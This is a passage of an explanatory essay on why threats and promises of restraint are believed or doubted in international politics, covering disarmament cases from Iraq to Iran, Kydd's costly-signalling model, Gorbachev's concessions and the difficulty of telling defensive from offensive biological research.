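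Respondents rated on five-point scales how likely China was to challenge American forces if Washington refused, which measured the credibility of China's threat, and how likely it was to do so even if Washington agreed, which measured the credibility of its promise. Chinese superiority made the threat more credible by 0.40 points and the promise less credible by 0.18. A record of restraint towards Vietnam made the promise more credible by 0.34 points and left the threat almost unchanged. That record also made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist.

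On balance, Chinese strength still made respondents readier to give way, because it added more to the credibility of the threat than it took from the credibility of the promise. The median respondent thought China only as likely as not to act on its threat, so fear could still rise considerably. The researchers suggest that a state whose threats nobody doubts might gain little from extra strength and still lose trust. That description fits the United States, but the experiment did not test the idea. The effects were also small compared with the differences between individuals, as each of the two varied facts alone explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in how far people believed the promise. And the respondents were thinking about a few islands that their own country regarded as belonging to neither party, a very different position from that of a ruler who fears for his life.

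### The assurance dilemma

When a state takes steps to make a threat believable, it weakens its promise not to carry out the threat if the target complies. Pauly calls this trade-off the "assurance dilemma." Bombers on a nearby runway make an attack more likely if the target refuses, but they also make it look as if the state has already decided to attack.

He finds several reasons why a target might expect punishment even if it complies. It may face many demands at once, so that giving way on weapons leaves it under sanctions for something else. It may face several opponents, one of which could attack after another has settled. A full confession may also reveal new information to its enemies and prompt new threats. The threatening state can partly remedy these problems by tying each punishment to a single demand, restraining allies who might wreck a bargain, or showing the target how much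 it already knows.

Promises of restraint can be harder to believe when a state faces several demands at once. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa was under pressure both to give up its secret nuclear weapons programme and to end apartheid, and its leaders concluded that concessions on the weapons would bring no relief from sanctions. The Reagan administration tried to separate the issues until Congress passed comprehensive sanctions against apartheid. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, but Pauly attributes this to its white leaders' wish to keep them from a Black-majority government rather than to foreign reassurance.

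Pauly also counted the threats and assurances in the National Security Strategy, the document in which American presidents set out their foreign policy. Since 1987, its editions have contained on average thirteen times as many threats as promises to spare those who comply. The count covers only published statements, and American diplomats have often said more in private, as they did to Libya.

### Iraq

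After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and said that the ban on Iraqi oil exports would then end. American leaders soon added another condition. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, said the United States did not accept that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons, and in 1998 Congress made the removal of Saddam Hussein official policy.

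Iraq destroyed its weapons programmes and let inspectors in, but it never gave a full account. According to Pauly, who used recordings that American forces captured in 2003, it tended to admit what it thought its enemies already knew. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." His deputy Tariq Aziz complained to the UN inspectors that their motives were political, so Iraq had no guarantee against attack no matter how much of their programme it carried out.

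In 2002 and 2003 the Bush administration again demanded that Iraq disarm. Jervis, quoted by Cebul and colleagues, thought the administration undercut its own threats by refusing to promise that Saddam could stay in power if he complied. Its final ultimatum, in March 2003, required Saddam and his sons to leave the country within 48 hours, a demand he could not have met by disclosing anything about weapons. American search teams found no stockpiles after the invasion.

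Saddam had other reasons for secrecy. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had not wanted Iran to see how weak Iraq was. Some evidence also suggests he expected other powers to limit any American attack. If so, he underestimated the threat as well as distrusting the promise. Nobody offered him an assurance about his own survival, which might have led him to disclose more.

### Libya and what North Korea made of it

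Libya is the usual example of success. In December 2003 Muammar Qaddafi announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Pauly finds that the invasion of Iraq, which many people at the time credited for this decision, made Qaddafi ask for more reassurance, as did Saddam's capture, because he feared that Washington and London meant to disarm him and attack anyway. The two governments excluded officials who might have spoiled the talks. They also showed him intelligence they had gathered by penetrating the smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, so that he knew he would reveal little by confessing. Qaddafi repeatedly asked for and received assurances that the United States would not seek to remove him.

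In 2011, as Qaddafi's forces advanced on rebel cities, the Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians. NATO aircraft then helped the rebels overthrow Qaddafi, and rebels killed him in October. Russia and China, which had let the resolution pass by abstaining, later accused NATO of using it to change a government. Pauly says the United States and Britain reneged on their disarmament bargain with Qaddafi, while Cebul and colleagues say only that Washington arguably did. Western governments said they had acted because of the threat to civilians and that the weapons agreement gave Qaddafi no licence for a massacre. This is a reasonable defence of the intervention, but it does little to reassure the next ruler who is thinking of disarming, because he also wants protection against reasons for attack that nobody has thought of yet.

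In March 2011, during the bombing of Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had used sweet words about security to coax Libya into disarming and had then swallowed the country up by force. North Korea repeated the argument after a nuclear test in 2016, adding Saddam Hussein as a second example. In 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya's disarmament in 2003 as a model for talks with Kim Jong Un. Vice-President Mike Pence then warned that matters could end as they had in Libya if Kim made no deal. Together, the two remarks gave North Korean officials strong evidence that disarmament and overthrow were linked.

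Libya cannot explain why North Korea wanted the bomb, though. Its first nuclear test took place in 2006, five years before Qaddafi fell.

### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads, the world's third-largest arsenal, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia, and the last left in 1996. In return, the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum in December 1994. They promised to respect Ukraine's borders, refrain from force and economic coercion, and consult if questions arose about these commitments. They also promised to seek Security Council action if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have suggested a duty to fight.

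Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Vladimir Putin argued in 2014 that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state, with which Russia had signed nothing. Sergei Lavrov, his foreign minister, later said that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. The text of the Budapest Memorandum contradicts this.

Russia broke the promise it made to Ukraine in the Budapest Memorandum, while the United States arguably kept its own by consulting, imposing sanctions and sending arms. But that distinction is unlikely to reassure many potential nuclear states. Days before the 2022 invasion, Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine had given up its nuclear weapons and received no security in return. It is uncertain whether the warheads would have protected Ukraine, which would have had to gain control of them and maintain them against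 the wishes of both Washington and Moscow.

Russian leaders complain that NATO's expansion broke an American promise. In February 1990 James Baker, then secretary of state, told Mikhail Gorbachev in talks on German unification that NATO's jurisdiction would not move one inch to the east. The treaty that settled Germany's status later that year restricted foreign forces in the former East Germany but did not cover countries further east, several of which joined NATO from 1999 onwards. Gorbachev said in 2014 that nobody had discussed NATO's expansion into eastern Europe at the time, but that it violated the spirit of what he had been told. The Russian grievance may be sincere, but it also gives Moscow an excuse for breaking a written promise of its own.

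### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers came closest to the remedies Pauly describes. The Obama administration limited the negotiations to the nuclear programme, leaving out Iran's missiles and foreign policy. It separated nuclear sanctions from other sanctions and helped to shape the law under which Congress could review the deal. Pauly finds that Iran entered negotiations only after the threat of an Israeli attack had receded, which is evidence against the view that threats alone produced the agreement.

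Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below weapons grade, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could watch its enrichment plants continuously and follow its uranium from the mine onwards. If Iran refused them entry to a suspicious site, a commission could settle the matter within 24 days. In return, the other parties lifted their nuclear sanctions.

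In March 2015, before the Iran nuclear deal was concluded, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen." Donald Trump did so in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Trump objected that those limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. His secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, then announced twelve demands covering all these subjects, recombining issues that the Obama administration had separated.

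Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then exceeded them step by step, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. When the Biden administration tried to revive the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it. American negotiators replied that no president could give one.

In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran two days before the next round of talks was due. The United States joined on 22 June and bombed three nuclear sites. Washington and its allies could point to uranium enriched far beyond ordinary civilian need, and to an IAEA board resolution, passed the day before Israel attacked, that found Iran in breach of its obligations. Iranian officials said the resolution had given the attackers a pretext. On 28 February 2026, after another month of negotiations, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.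 Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, indicated that they wanted the regime to fall.

A ceasefire followed in April, and in June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum of broad principles for ending the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). They disagreed almost at once about what Iran had accepted. Vice-President J.D. Vance spoke of a first step towards permanently ending a weapons programme, according to AFP's *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US* (2026). On the same day, Iran's spokesman denied that Iran had made any new commitment, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision* (2026). Fighting resumed on 8 July.

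Inspectors have not entered Iran's bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that in the last quarter they visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, and that Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The missing uranium may be one of Iran's few remaining bargaining chips, and an honest account of where it is would also tell Iran's enemies where to strike. The Western governments think a peaceful Iran would have every reason to clear the matter up, so inspections could remain blocked even if both sides are sincere about their fears.

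Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in October that his country had no trust in the Americans because earlier diplomacy had ended in war, according to *We have no trust in the Americans* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. In November he asked for guarantees that Washington was serious and for an agreement that there would be no further war. Trump called Iran's terms unacceptable, according to Reuters' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026). In early December Araghchi nevertheless said that Iran would stay in the talks, according to *Иран не выйдет из переговоров, несмотря на атаки США, заявил Аракчи* (2026) from РИА Новости, Russia's state news agency. Pauly argues that a target never needs complete trust, because it may accept a risk of betrayal to escape something worse. Iran may be accepting that risk, though it could also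 be playing for time.

### Whether the distrust has other causes

Governments that distrust Washington may have reasons that no American promise could remove. An official enemy helps a dictatorship explain poverty and justify its police, and foreign inspectors threaten any state that depends on secrecy. Nuclear weapons also bring prestige and the freedom to put pressure on neighbours. On this reading, these governments cite Libya and the 2018 withdrawal to defend choices they had already made.

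North Korea provides the best support for the view that some adversaries pursue nuclear weapons whatever the United States promises. In a 1994 agreement it froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil, two power reactors and a promise of formal American assurances against nuclear attack, but it later built a secret uranium enrichment programme. In September 2005 the United States declared in writing that it did not intend to attack or invade North Korea, and thirteen months later North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. North Korea's defenders reply that the reactors were years late, and that the US Treasury moved against a bank holding North Korean money the same week as the 2005 statement. Iran also hid enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow long before Trump left the nuclear deal.

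However, there is some evidence that better assurances change adversaries' behaviour, which they would not do if hostile aims explained everything. Pauly finds that, in his four cases, concessions followed more closely when promises became more credible than when threats did, and Iran did accept and keep tight limits while it was receiving something in return. But some of his evidence points the other way. In 2003 Iran scaled back its work on a weapon because it feared an American attack, without receiving any assurance, although it moved some of the remaining work underground. Four cases also cannot show how often concessions follow credible promises, and leaders who ask for promises may already have decided to make a deal.

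The two explanations are compatible, since a government can want a bomb for prestige and also have sound reasons to fear giving it up. American policy can affect only that fear, which the events of 2011, 2018 and 2025 strengthened.

### China's no-first-use pledge and an understanding on military AI

American officials discount a rival's promises in much the same way. On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China pledged never to use nuclear weapons first in any circumstances, and it has repeated the pledge since. In 2020 Admiral Charles Richard, who commanded American nuclear forces, told senators he could drive a truck through the policy. The Pentagon believes China would consider using nuclear weapons first if a conventional attack threatened the survival of its nuclear forces, or if defeat in a war over Taiwan endangered Communist Party rule.

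For decades, China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first was easier to believe because it had few warheads and apparently stored most of them apart from their missiles, which would have made a surprise attack difficult. The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and at more than 600 in 2024, and expects over 1,000 warheads by 2030. China says it needs a force that can survive an American first strike and penetrate missile defences. It also points out that the United States has refused to make the same pledge, and in 2024 it proposed a no-first-use treaty among the five established nuclear powers. American doubts about the pledge have grown with Chinese strength, as they did among the respondents in the 2018 experiment. Inspections could not confirm the pledge, because the same missiles can be used to retaliate or to strike first.

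A recent American account of an understanding with China raises the same difficulty in the newer field of military artificial intelligence (AI). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a television interviewer that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, whatever decisions AI might make (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His reported remarks did not mention a written text. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

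A written text would at least fix what each side had promised. Whether each side kept its promise would still be very hard to check. An officer who approves whatever target the software proposes has been involved in some sense, and a software update could remove that officer without changing anything a satellite could see. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), the two governments had reached a more practical agreement in September, on a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. Each side can test the channel by seeing whether the other answers.

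## Which actions make restraint believable

Game theorists call a promise such as China's no-first-use pledge cheap talk because it is equally easy to make whether or not the government means it. The small arsenal that once made the pledge easier to believe was a costly signal, an action that a security-seeking state can accept and an expansionist one would avoid.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out when signals of restraint can succeed, and he developed the argument in his 2005 book. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

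### Steps that an expansionist state would refuse

Suppose a state can cut its forces to win a rival's trust, and that being trusted is worth 3 to it. A security-seeking state loses 1 by making the cut, because it becomes a little easier to attack. An expansionist state loses 4, because it becomes just as exposed and also gives up conquests it had hoped to make. The security-seeking state gains 2 overall and makes the cut, while the expansionist state would lose 1 and so keeps its forces. A rival who knows these numbers can therefore treat the cut as proof that the state seeks security. If the expansionist state lost only 2 by cutting, both kinds of state would do it and a rival would learn nothing from it. If the security-seeking state lost 5, neither would make the cut.

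Kydd thinks there is always some step that a non-expansionist state would take to show restraint and an expansionist one would not. Both suffer equally if a rival exploits their restraint, but the expansionist state also loses a chance to exploit the rival, so it always loses more from the same step.

His model has two rounds, the first with low stakes and the second with high stakes. In each round, two states choose at the same time between restraint and arming, and each sees the other's first choice before making its second. We can reuse the payoffs from the earlier worked example for a security-seeking state: 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for arming alone, 1 if both arm and −2 for restraint that the rival exploits. An expansionist state instead gets 2 for mutual restraint and 3 for arming alone, and its other payoffs are the same. Let p be the probability that the rival is security-seeking,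 and s the size of the first round as a fraction of the second.

A state that holds back in the first round wins the trust of a security-seeking rival in the second. That raises its payoff from 1 to 3, whichever kind of state it is, so first-round restraint brings 2p on average. An expansionist state pays for this by losing 1 in the first round if the rival also holds back and 3 if the rival arms, an average of s(3 − 2p). A security-seeking state gains 1 where the expansionist one loses 1, so it pays only s(3 − 4p). The first round separates them if

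s(3 − 4p) < 2p < s(3 − 2p).

| Initial trust (p) | Smallest first step that an expansionist state would refuse | Largest first step that a security-seeking state would risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% of the main stakes | 100% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 7.1% | 7.7% |

There is always a gap between the last two columns, which is why Kydd wrote that security-seeking states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with." But deep mistrust makes the gap very narrow. At a trust of 0.1, both governments would have to judge the size of a concession to within a tenth. Offensive realists call this a Goldilocks problem and doubt that real concessions are often the right size.

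A rival also has to guess how much a state gives up by taking a step, so a gesture usually shifts the rival's trust without removing its doubt. Suppose an observer starts with a 0.3 probability, or odds of 3 to 7, that the other state is security-seeking. To reach 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, the observer needs evidence seven times as likely to come from a security-seeking state as from an expansionist one. An observer who starts at 0.5 needs evidence only three times as likely, but one who starts at 0.1 needs evidence 27 times as likely.

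If a gesture is twice as likely from a security-seeking state as from an expansionist one, it would raise an observer's probability that the state is security-seeking from 0.3 to 0.46. Three such gestures would raise it to 0.77, which is enough, but only if each is independent evidence. If an expansionist state would have made all three because it was short of money, the second and third add very little.

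### What happened when people played the game

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's two-round game on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, at an economics laboratory at Purdue University. They collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions of 24 to 43 games each.

Each game paired two players at random and gave each one the incentives of either a security-seeking or an expansionist state. In the second round, a security-seeking player earned $1 if both cooperated, 67 cents for defecting against a cooperator, 33 cents if both defected and nothing for cooperating alone. An expansionist player earned $1 for defecting against a cooperator and 67 cents if both cooperated, with the other payoffs unchanged. The first round paid between a fifth and twice as much as the second. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was security-seeking,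 which was one in three, one in two or two in three. After the first round they guessed their partner's type, earning 50 cents if right, and said how sure they were.

Yoder and Haynes chose conditions to favour cooperation. The model predicted that security-seeking players would cooperate in the first round in 17 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust. In 14 of them, it predicted that pairs of security-seeking players would always cooperate in the second round.

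The players' choices changed in the directions Kydd expected. Pairs of security-seeking players cooperated most after a first round of middling importance. When the first round mattered little, expansionist players often cooperated to disguise themselves, and fewer than 60 per cent of cooperative moves came from security-seeking players. When it mattered most, nearly 85 per cent did, but security-seeking players cooperated much less often. Players also trusted a cooperative partner more when cooperation had been riskier.

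However, security-seeking pairs cooperated far less than the model predicted. With all levels of trust combined, their cooperation rate in the second round peaked at just over 40 per cent. With the most initial trust, it peaked at 54 per cent. With the least, these pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at middling stakes. Kydd's book had treated initial mistrust as no bar to reassurance, but it was a large obstacle in the laboratory. The narrowing gap in his own model also suggests that mistrust makes reassurance harder.

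Security-seeking players defected out of fear 43.4 per cent of the time in situations where cooperating in the first round would have paid better, given how the other players actually behaved. In one such situation, cooperation earned 91 cents on average and defection 65. These defectors also learned less from their partners' behaviour. When a partner cooperated, their trust rose by 0.19, compared with 0.25 for players who had cooperated themselves, and they identified the partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent. Practice did not change how people played. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as an account of rational states but describes how some people behave.

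The experiment may well make reassurance look easier than it is, because the players knew the exact odds that a partner was expansionist and exactly what each outcome was worth to each type. Foreign ministers lack that information, though they may reason better than students playing for a dollar.

### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd's main historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985 and wanted to end an arms race that his country could hardly afford. His first gestures persuaded few people in Washington. That summer he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration called this propaganda and pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests. A state that has recently tested gives up little by pausing, so its rivals can learn little about its intentions from the pause.

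The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned a whole class of land-based missiles and let each side inspect the other. Under it, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Kydd regards the treaty as the first important costly signal of the period. In 1988 Gorbachev began withdrawing the Soviet army from Afghanistan. That December he told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. He promised to withdraw six tank divisions from eastern Europe, along with units that specialised in crossing rivers under attack, which an army needs mainly when it is advancing.

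An earlier Soviet troop cut had done little to build American trust. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced a reduction to about 2.4 million troops. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021) shows that the Eisenhower administration largely believed him. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, accepted the figures and correctly explained that Khrushchev meant to rely on missiles instead. American officials therefore saw no loss of Soviet offensive power, and they trusted him no more than before. Eisenhower worried about "one lie out of twelve truths" and sent another U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union, which the Soviets shot down that May. Khrushchev had given up forces he thought he could do without, and an expansionist leader might have done the same.

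Bowen argues that officials believe a concession is sincere when the leader making it risks his own political position. Khrushchev and Gorbachev both took that risk by overriding their generals to make cuts. American officials recognised both cuts as sincere attempts to reassure them, but misread four of the nine Soviet gestures that Bowen studied.

American officials recognised Gorbachev's gesture as sincere but still did not trust the Soviet Union. In 1988 they thought he had taken so much political risk that his opponents might overthrow him, and a successor could have rebuilt the army. The risk that made the gesture believable also made it look temporary, an example of the commitment problem.

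George H. W. Bush took office in January 1989 and ordered a long review of policy towards Moscow. In March, Magstadt (1989) was still asking in *Gorbachev and Glasnost*, a Cato Institute analysis, whether people could take so "canny and clever" a leader at his word. Bowen finds that Bush began to change his view of Soviet intentions only when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989. By then Gorbachev had let Communist governments fall across eastern Europe without sending troops to save them. Of all his steps, this was probably the hardest to reverse and the one an expansionist leader would have been least willing to take.

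It is difficult to say which of these persuaded Bush, because the Malta meeting came weeks after the Berlin Wall opened, and Yarhi-Milo found that leaders give great weight to personal meetings. Reagan, who had met Gorbachev several times, had changed his mind much earlier. In May 1988, months before the troop cut, he stood in Red Square and said that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another time. By 1991 American trust could survive bad news. Soviet troops killed more than a dozen people in Vilnius that January, but Bush still went to Moscow in July to sign START, a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons.

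### Reforms at home

Some American officials had started to trust Gorbachev for reasons unrelated to weapons. In December 1986 he let the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, later wrote that this impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. The government also loosened censorship and let more people emigrate, and a party conference in 1988 approved contested elections. A senior CIA analyst recalled that by the end of that year nobody could easily dismiss the changes as talk.

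Roseanne McManus and her co-authors argue that domestic choices are often more useful than arms cuts for building trust, according to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*. They extend Kydd's game to include how much the value of a step depends on what the rival does next. A state that cuts its army may suffer badly if the rival does not, while a state that frees a dissident gets much the same result whatever the rival does.

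The upper limit in the table above disappears if a step's value depends little enough on the rival. A security-seeking state will carry out a reform it wants for its own sake even if it is almost certain that the rival is hostile, so the reform can be large enough for everyone to notice. With the model's illustrative payoffs, this requires at least 45 per cent of the step's value to be independent of the rival. The model helps to explain how trust began to grow before the INF Treaty, when neither side would risk large cuts.

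A government's domestic choices reveal its foreign aims only if the two are linked, and that link varies from country to country. When General Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in 1961, his past Communist connections meant that American analysts could not rule out that he was a Communist agent. The United States at first withheld support, while Park suppressed Communists and pushed through economic reforms. In November, President Kennedy received him at the White House. Park's methods were authoritarian, but they showed that he sided with the United States against the Communists.

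Both cases fit the theory, but the theorists selected them, and Gorbachev's reforms overlapped with his military concessions. Economic reform was poor evidence about Soviet aims, since an expansionist state wants a healthy economy too. Some Western sceptics thought Gorbachev wanted a respite before competing harder. Freeing critics and loosening censorship were better evidence, because a government preparing its people for confrontation has good reason to silence critics.

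### Danger, imitation and suspicion

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that the actions that reveal peaceful motives usually leave a state more open to attack. He thinks this is true even under the conditions theorists consider most favourable, when defence has the advantage and observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Jervis called that situation doubly stable. Montgomery agrees that it is safe but thinks states learn little about each other's motives in it, because even an expansionist state will buy defensive weapons. A state that wants to prove its motives must therefore make concessions large enough to put itself in danger. He concludes that a state can reveal its motives safely only if observers can tell offence from defence and neither has the advantage.

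Charles Glaser, a leading defensive realist, argues that a state arming against a peaceful rival rather than risking a concession may start an arms race that leaves it less safe than a failed concession would have. The Soviet Union kept thousands of nuclear warheads throughout Gorbachev's concessions, so he could take greater risks in cutting his tank forces than most leaders could.

Small concessions are safer but easier for an expansionist state to imitate. In the worked example, at an initial trust of 0.3, such a state would lose 0.24 by taking a first step worth a tenth of the main stakes, but would gain a chance of winning trust worth 0.6. It would therefore take the step and then exploit the rival when more was at stake. A rival that understands this will not become more trusting after a small concession, even if a security-seeking state made it honestly.

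A suspicious rival can also explain away a large concession as a trick or, as Dulles did with friendly Soviet behaviour, as a sign of weakness or necessity. This is sometimes reasonable. The Soviet economy was in serious trouble in the 1980s, and even an expansionist Soviet leader would have needed to save money. But such a leader could have done so by sending conscripts home from units that were of little use in an attack. Gorbachev's choice of which forces to withdraw was therefore better evidence of his intentions than the total number of troops he cut.

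### What a research programme can give up

Research offers few opportunities for concessions like these. Satellites can see the empty barracks when a tank division goes home, but a laboratory that abandons a line of experiments keeps its building and equipment, and its staff still know what they learned. An expansionist government gives up little by destroying stocks of a microbe if it can grow more from a small sample. Even the American renunciation of 1969 was open to this doubt. Research also fails to meet Montgomery's conditions for safe reassurance, because much of it serves attack and defence equally well.

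A government can more easily give up secrecy. If it opens its laboratories to foreign scientists, an honest programme may lose some commercial secrets and the privacy of its mistakes, while a hidden weapons programme would lose its cover. The losses are unequal, as Kydd's model requires. But an expansionist state that chooses which buildings to open loses almost nothing, since it can do the weapons work elsewhere. Opening laboratories therefore separates the two kinds of state only if the visitors can choose where to go. An honest government may find that too dangerous, because its defensive research includes a list of the diseases for which it has no vaccine, which would be very useful to an attacker.

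Domestic rules are another way to make restraint believable, if McManus and her co-authors are right. A government can make weapons work a crime for its own citizens, let its scientists publish and protect employees who report abuses. These rules make a secret programme harder to run, and a government may want them whatever its rivals do. Officials whose own government controls the press and courts may still put little trust in such rules. They know how easily their government could set them aside, and by mirror-imaging they may assume that the other government could do the same.

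## Why defensive biological research resembles weapons work

A scientist allowed into any foreign laboratory would still have to work out what it was for. This is unusually hard in biology, because a government that wants to protect people from a disease needs most of the same microbes, equipment and trained staff as one that wants to spread it. Koblentz (2009), in *Living Weapons*, calls this the multiuse dilemma, preferring "multiuse" to "dual use" because biotechnology has overlapping civilian, defensive and offensive applications. In a passage quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological Discombobulation* (2009), he adds that the line between military and civilian work has blurred as civilian institutes take up defensive research and armed forces use biotechnology for energy, materials and medicine.

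### The same microbes and methods

Biodefence is research and preparation to protect people against biological weapons, and vaccines are its most familiar product. Many vaccines contain a killed microbe, which the manufacturer must first grow in its live, dangerous form. Enemark (2006) points out in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that the same equipment could readily mass-produce a weapon. Researchers then expose vaccinated animals to the live microbe to see whether they survive, and engineers who design masks and alarms need airborne particles to test them.

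Even people who know a laboratory well can disagree about the purpose of its experiments. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the civilian branch of the Soviet weapons programme, said that scientists at Vector, a Siberian virus institute, had put genes from a dangerous virus into a vaccine virus as a step towards a new weapon. He said he knew the purpose because he had helped to run the programme. Vector's officials admitted the experiment but said they had wanted a better vaccine. Leitenberg (2004), in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, found that American army scientists were using a very similar method to develop vaccines, and that civilian researchers were using it against cancer. Leitenberg could not settle the dispute from the two accounts alone.

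In June 2001 the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, accused the German army's medical laboratories of doing offensive work, partly because they held a bacterium that carried antibiotic-resistance genes. The strain had come from a Swedish defence laboratory, and the genes were a routine laboratory marker. The group later accepted that this was "only basic research" but still wanted the army to destroy the bacteria.

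Koblentz (2004), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, concluded that few features of a weapons programme are both unique to it and easy for outsiders to detect. He also thinks that attack has a large advantage over defence, citing estimates that a new vaccine took eight to ten years to develop, while turning a microbe into a weapon took two or three. Biological weapons would then belong in the doubly dangerous category of Jervis's table, where even peaceful states arm as aggressors do. Koblentz does not expect most states to behave that way, because these weapons are illegal and depend on surprise, and so are unattractive to a government that mainly wants to be left alone.

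### Clues to purpose

A single experiment rarely shows whether work is defensive or offensive, so inspectors and intelligence services look at the circumstances around it. In 1993 an American military intelligence centre listed forty differences between a weapons plant and a legitimate one. An ordinary drug company sells products, fills bottles and buys raw materials in proportion to its output. A weapons plant has military funding and heavy security, sells nothing, fills munitions and uses raw materials in amounts that do not match its claimed output.

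Most clues that biological research is offensive rather than defensive concern scale, delivery, secrecy or military control. Scale is informative because an attacker needs far more of a microbe than a vaccine maker does. Delivery is probably the best clue, although drug companies also study how to give medicines as a fine spray. Leitenberg thinks experiments that combine a microbe with a munition or a spraying device are a plausible place to draw the line. Secrecy and military control are weaker clues, because companies keep secrets too and most NATO members have defensive programmes, usually under their defence ministries.

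UN inspectors in Iraq had plenty of clues but took years to agree on whether the plant at al-Hakam was made for weapons. Iraq said that it produced protein for animal feed. The plant stood in the desert behind a high fence and guard towers, with widely spaced buildings and underground cold stores. When inspectors first visited in September 1991, David Kelly was fairly sure that it was a weapons plant, but colleagues interpreted the same features differently. A second visit in 1994 showed that Iraq's explanations did not fit the equipment, yet UN staff in New York kept arguing into the autumn. They finally reached a verdict by combining many pieces of evidence, including Iraq's record of persistent lying. Richard Spertzel, the chief biological inspector, later said that they might never have forced Iraq to admit its programme if they had insisted on a "smoking gun."

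Iraq's habit of lying, which had been good evidence of a biological weapons programme in 1994, was a poor guide in 2003. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the Security Council that year that there could be "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had biological weapons. According to Koblentz, investigators later found that every American allegation about Iraqi biological weapons activity had been wrong.

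An accusation can also rest on capability alone. In May 2002 US Under Secretary of State John Bolton said that Cuba had at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort. Secretary of State Colin Powell explained that Cuba had the capacity to conduct such research. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar, objected that the same was probably true of every country in Europe. Fidel Castro declared Cuba's institutes open to visitors, and that October a private American group toured nine of them. The group did not intend its visit as an inspection, and it saw only five of the eleven institutes that Cuba had listed in its submissions under the Biological Weapons Convention.

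### The search for a dividing line

Leitenberg first looked for ways to distinguish offensive from defensive work in 1970, at a peace research institute in Stockholm. In a later version of the study, *Research and Development in (C)BW*, Leitenberg (1984) argued that the two could be distinguished "to a degree not commonly recognized", but only by making assumptions about the purpose of a country's whole programme. During the Second World War, the physicist Rudolf Peierls had correctly worked out the direction of Germany's atomic research from German scientists' published articles. Leitenberg suspected that this method worked because Peierls had already assumed what the research was for.

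By 2004 Leitenberg was calling his original conclusion circular, because an analyst had hoped to learn the programme's purpose from the experiment but needed to know that purpose to judge the experiment.

A study by Charles Piller and Keith Yamamoto shows what American biodefence could look like to a suspicious reader. They examined 329 biotechnology projects that the Pentagon funded between 1980 and 1986, and picked out 86 that seemed most clearly offensive. They thought 23 of these could help someone defeat vaccines. A biodefence manager would answer that he has to know how a vaccine might fail. Leitenberg asked Piller and Yamamoto for a fuller account of their criteria but did not get one.

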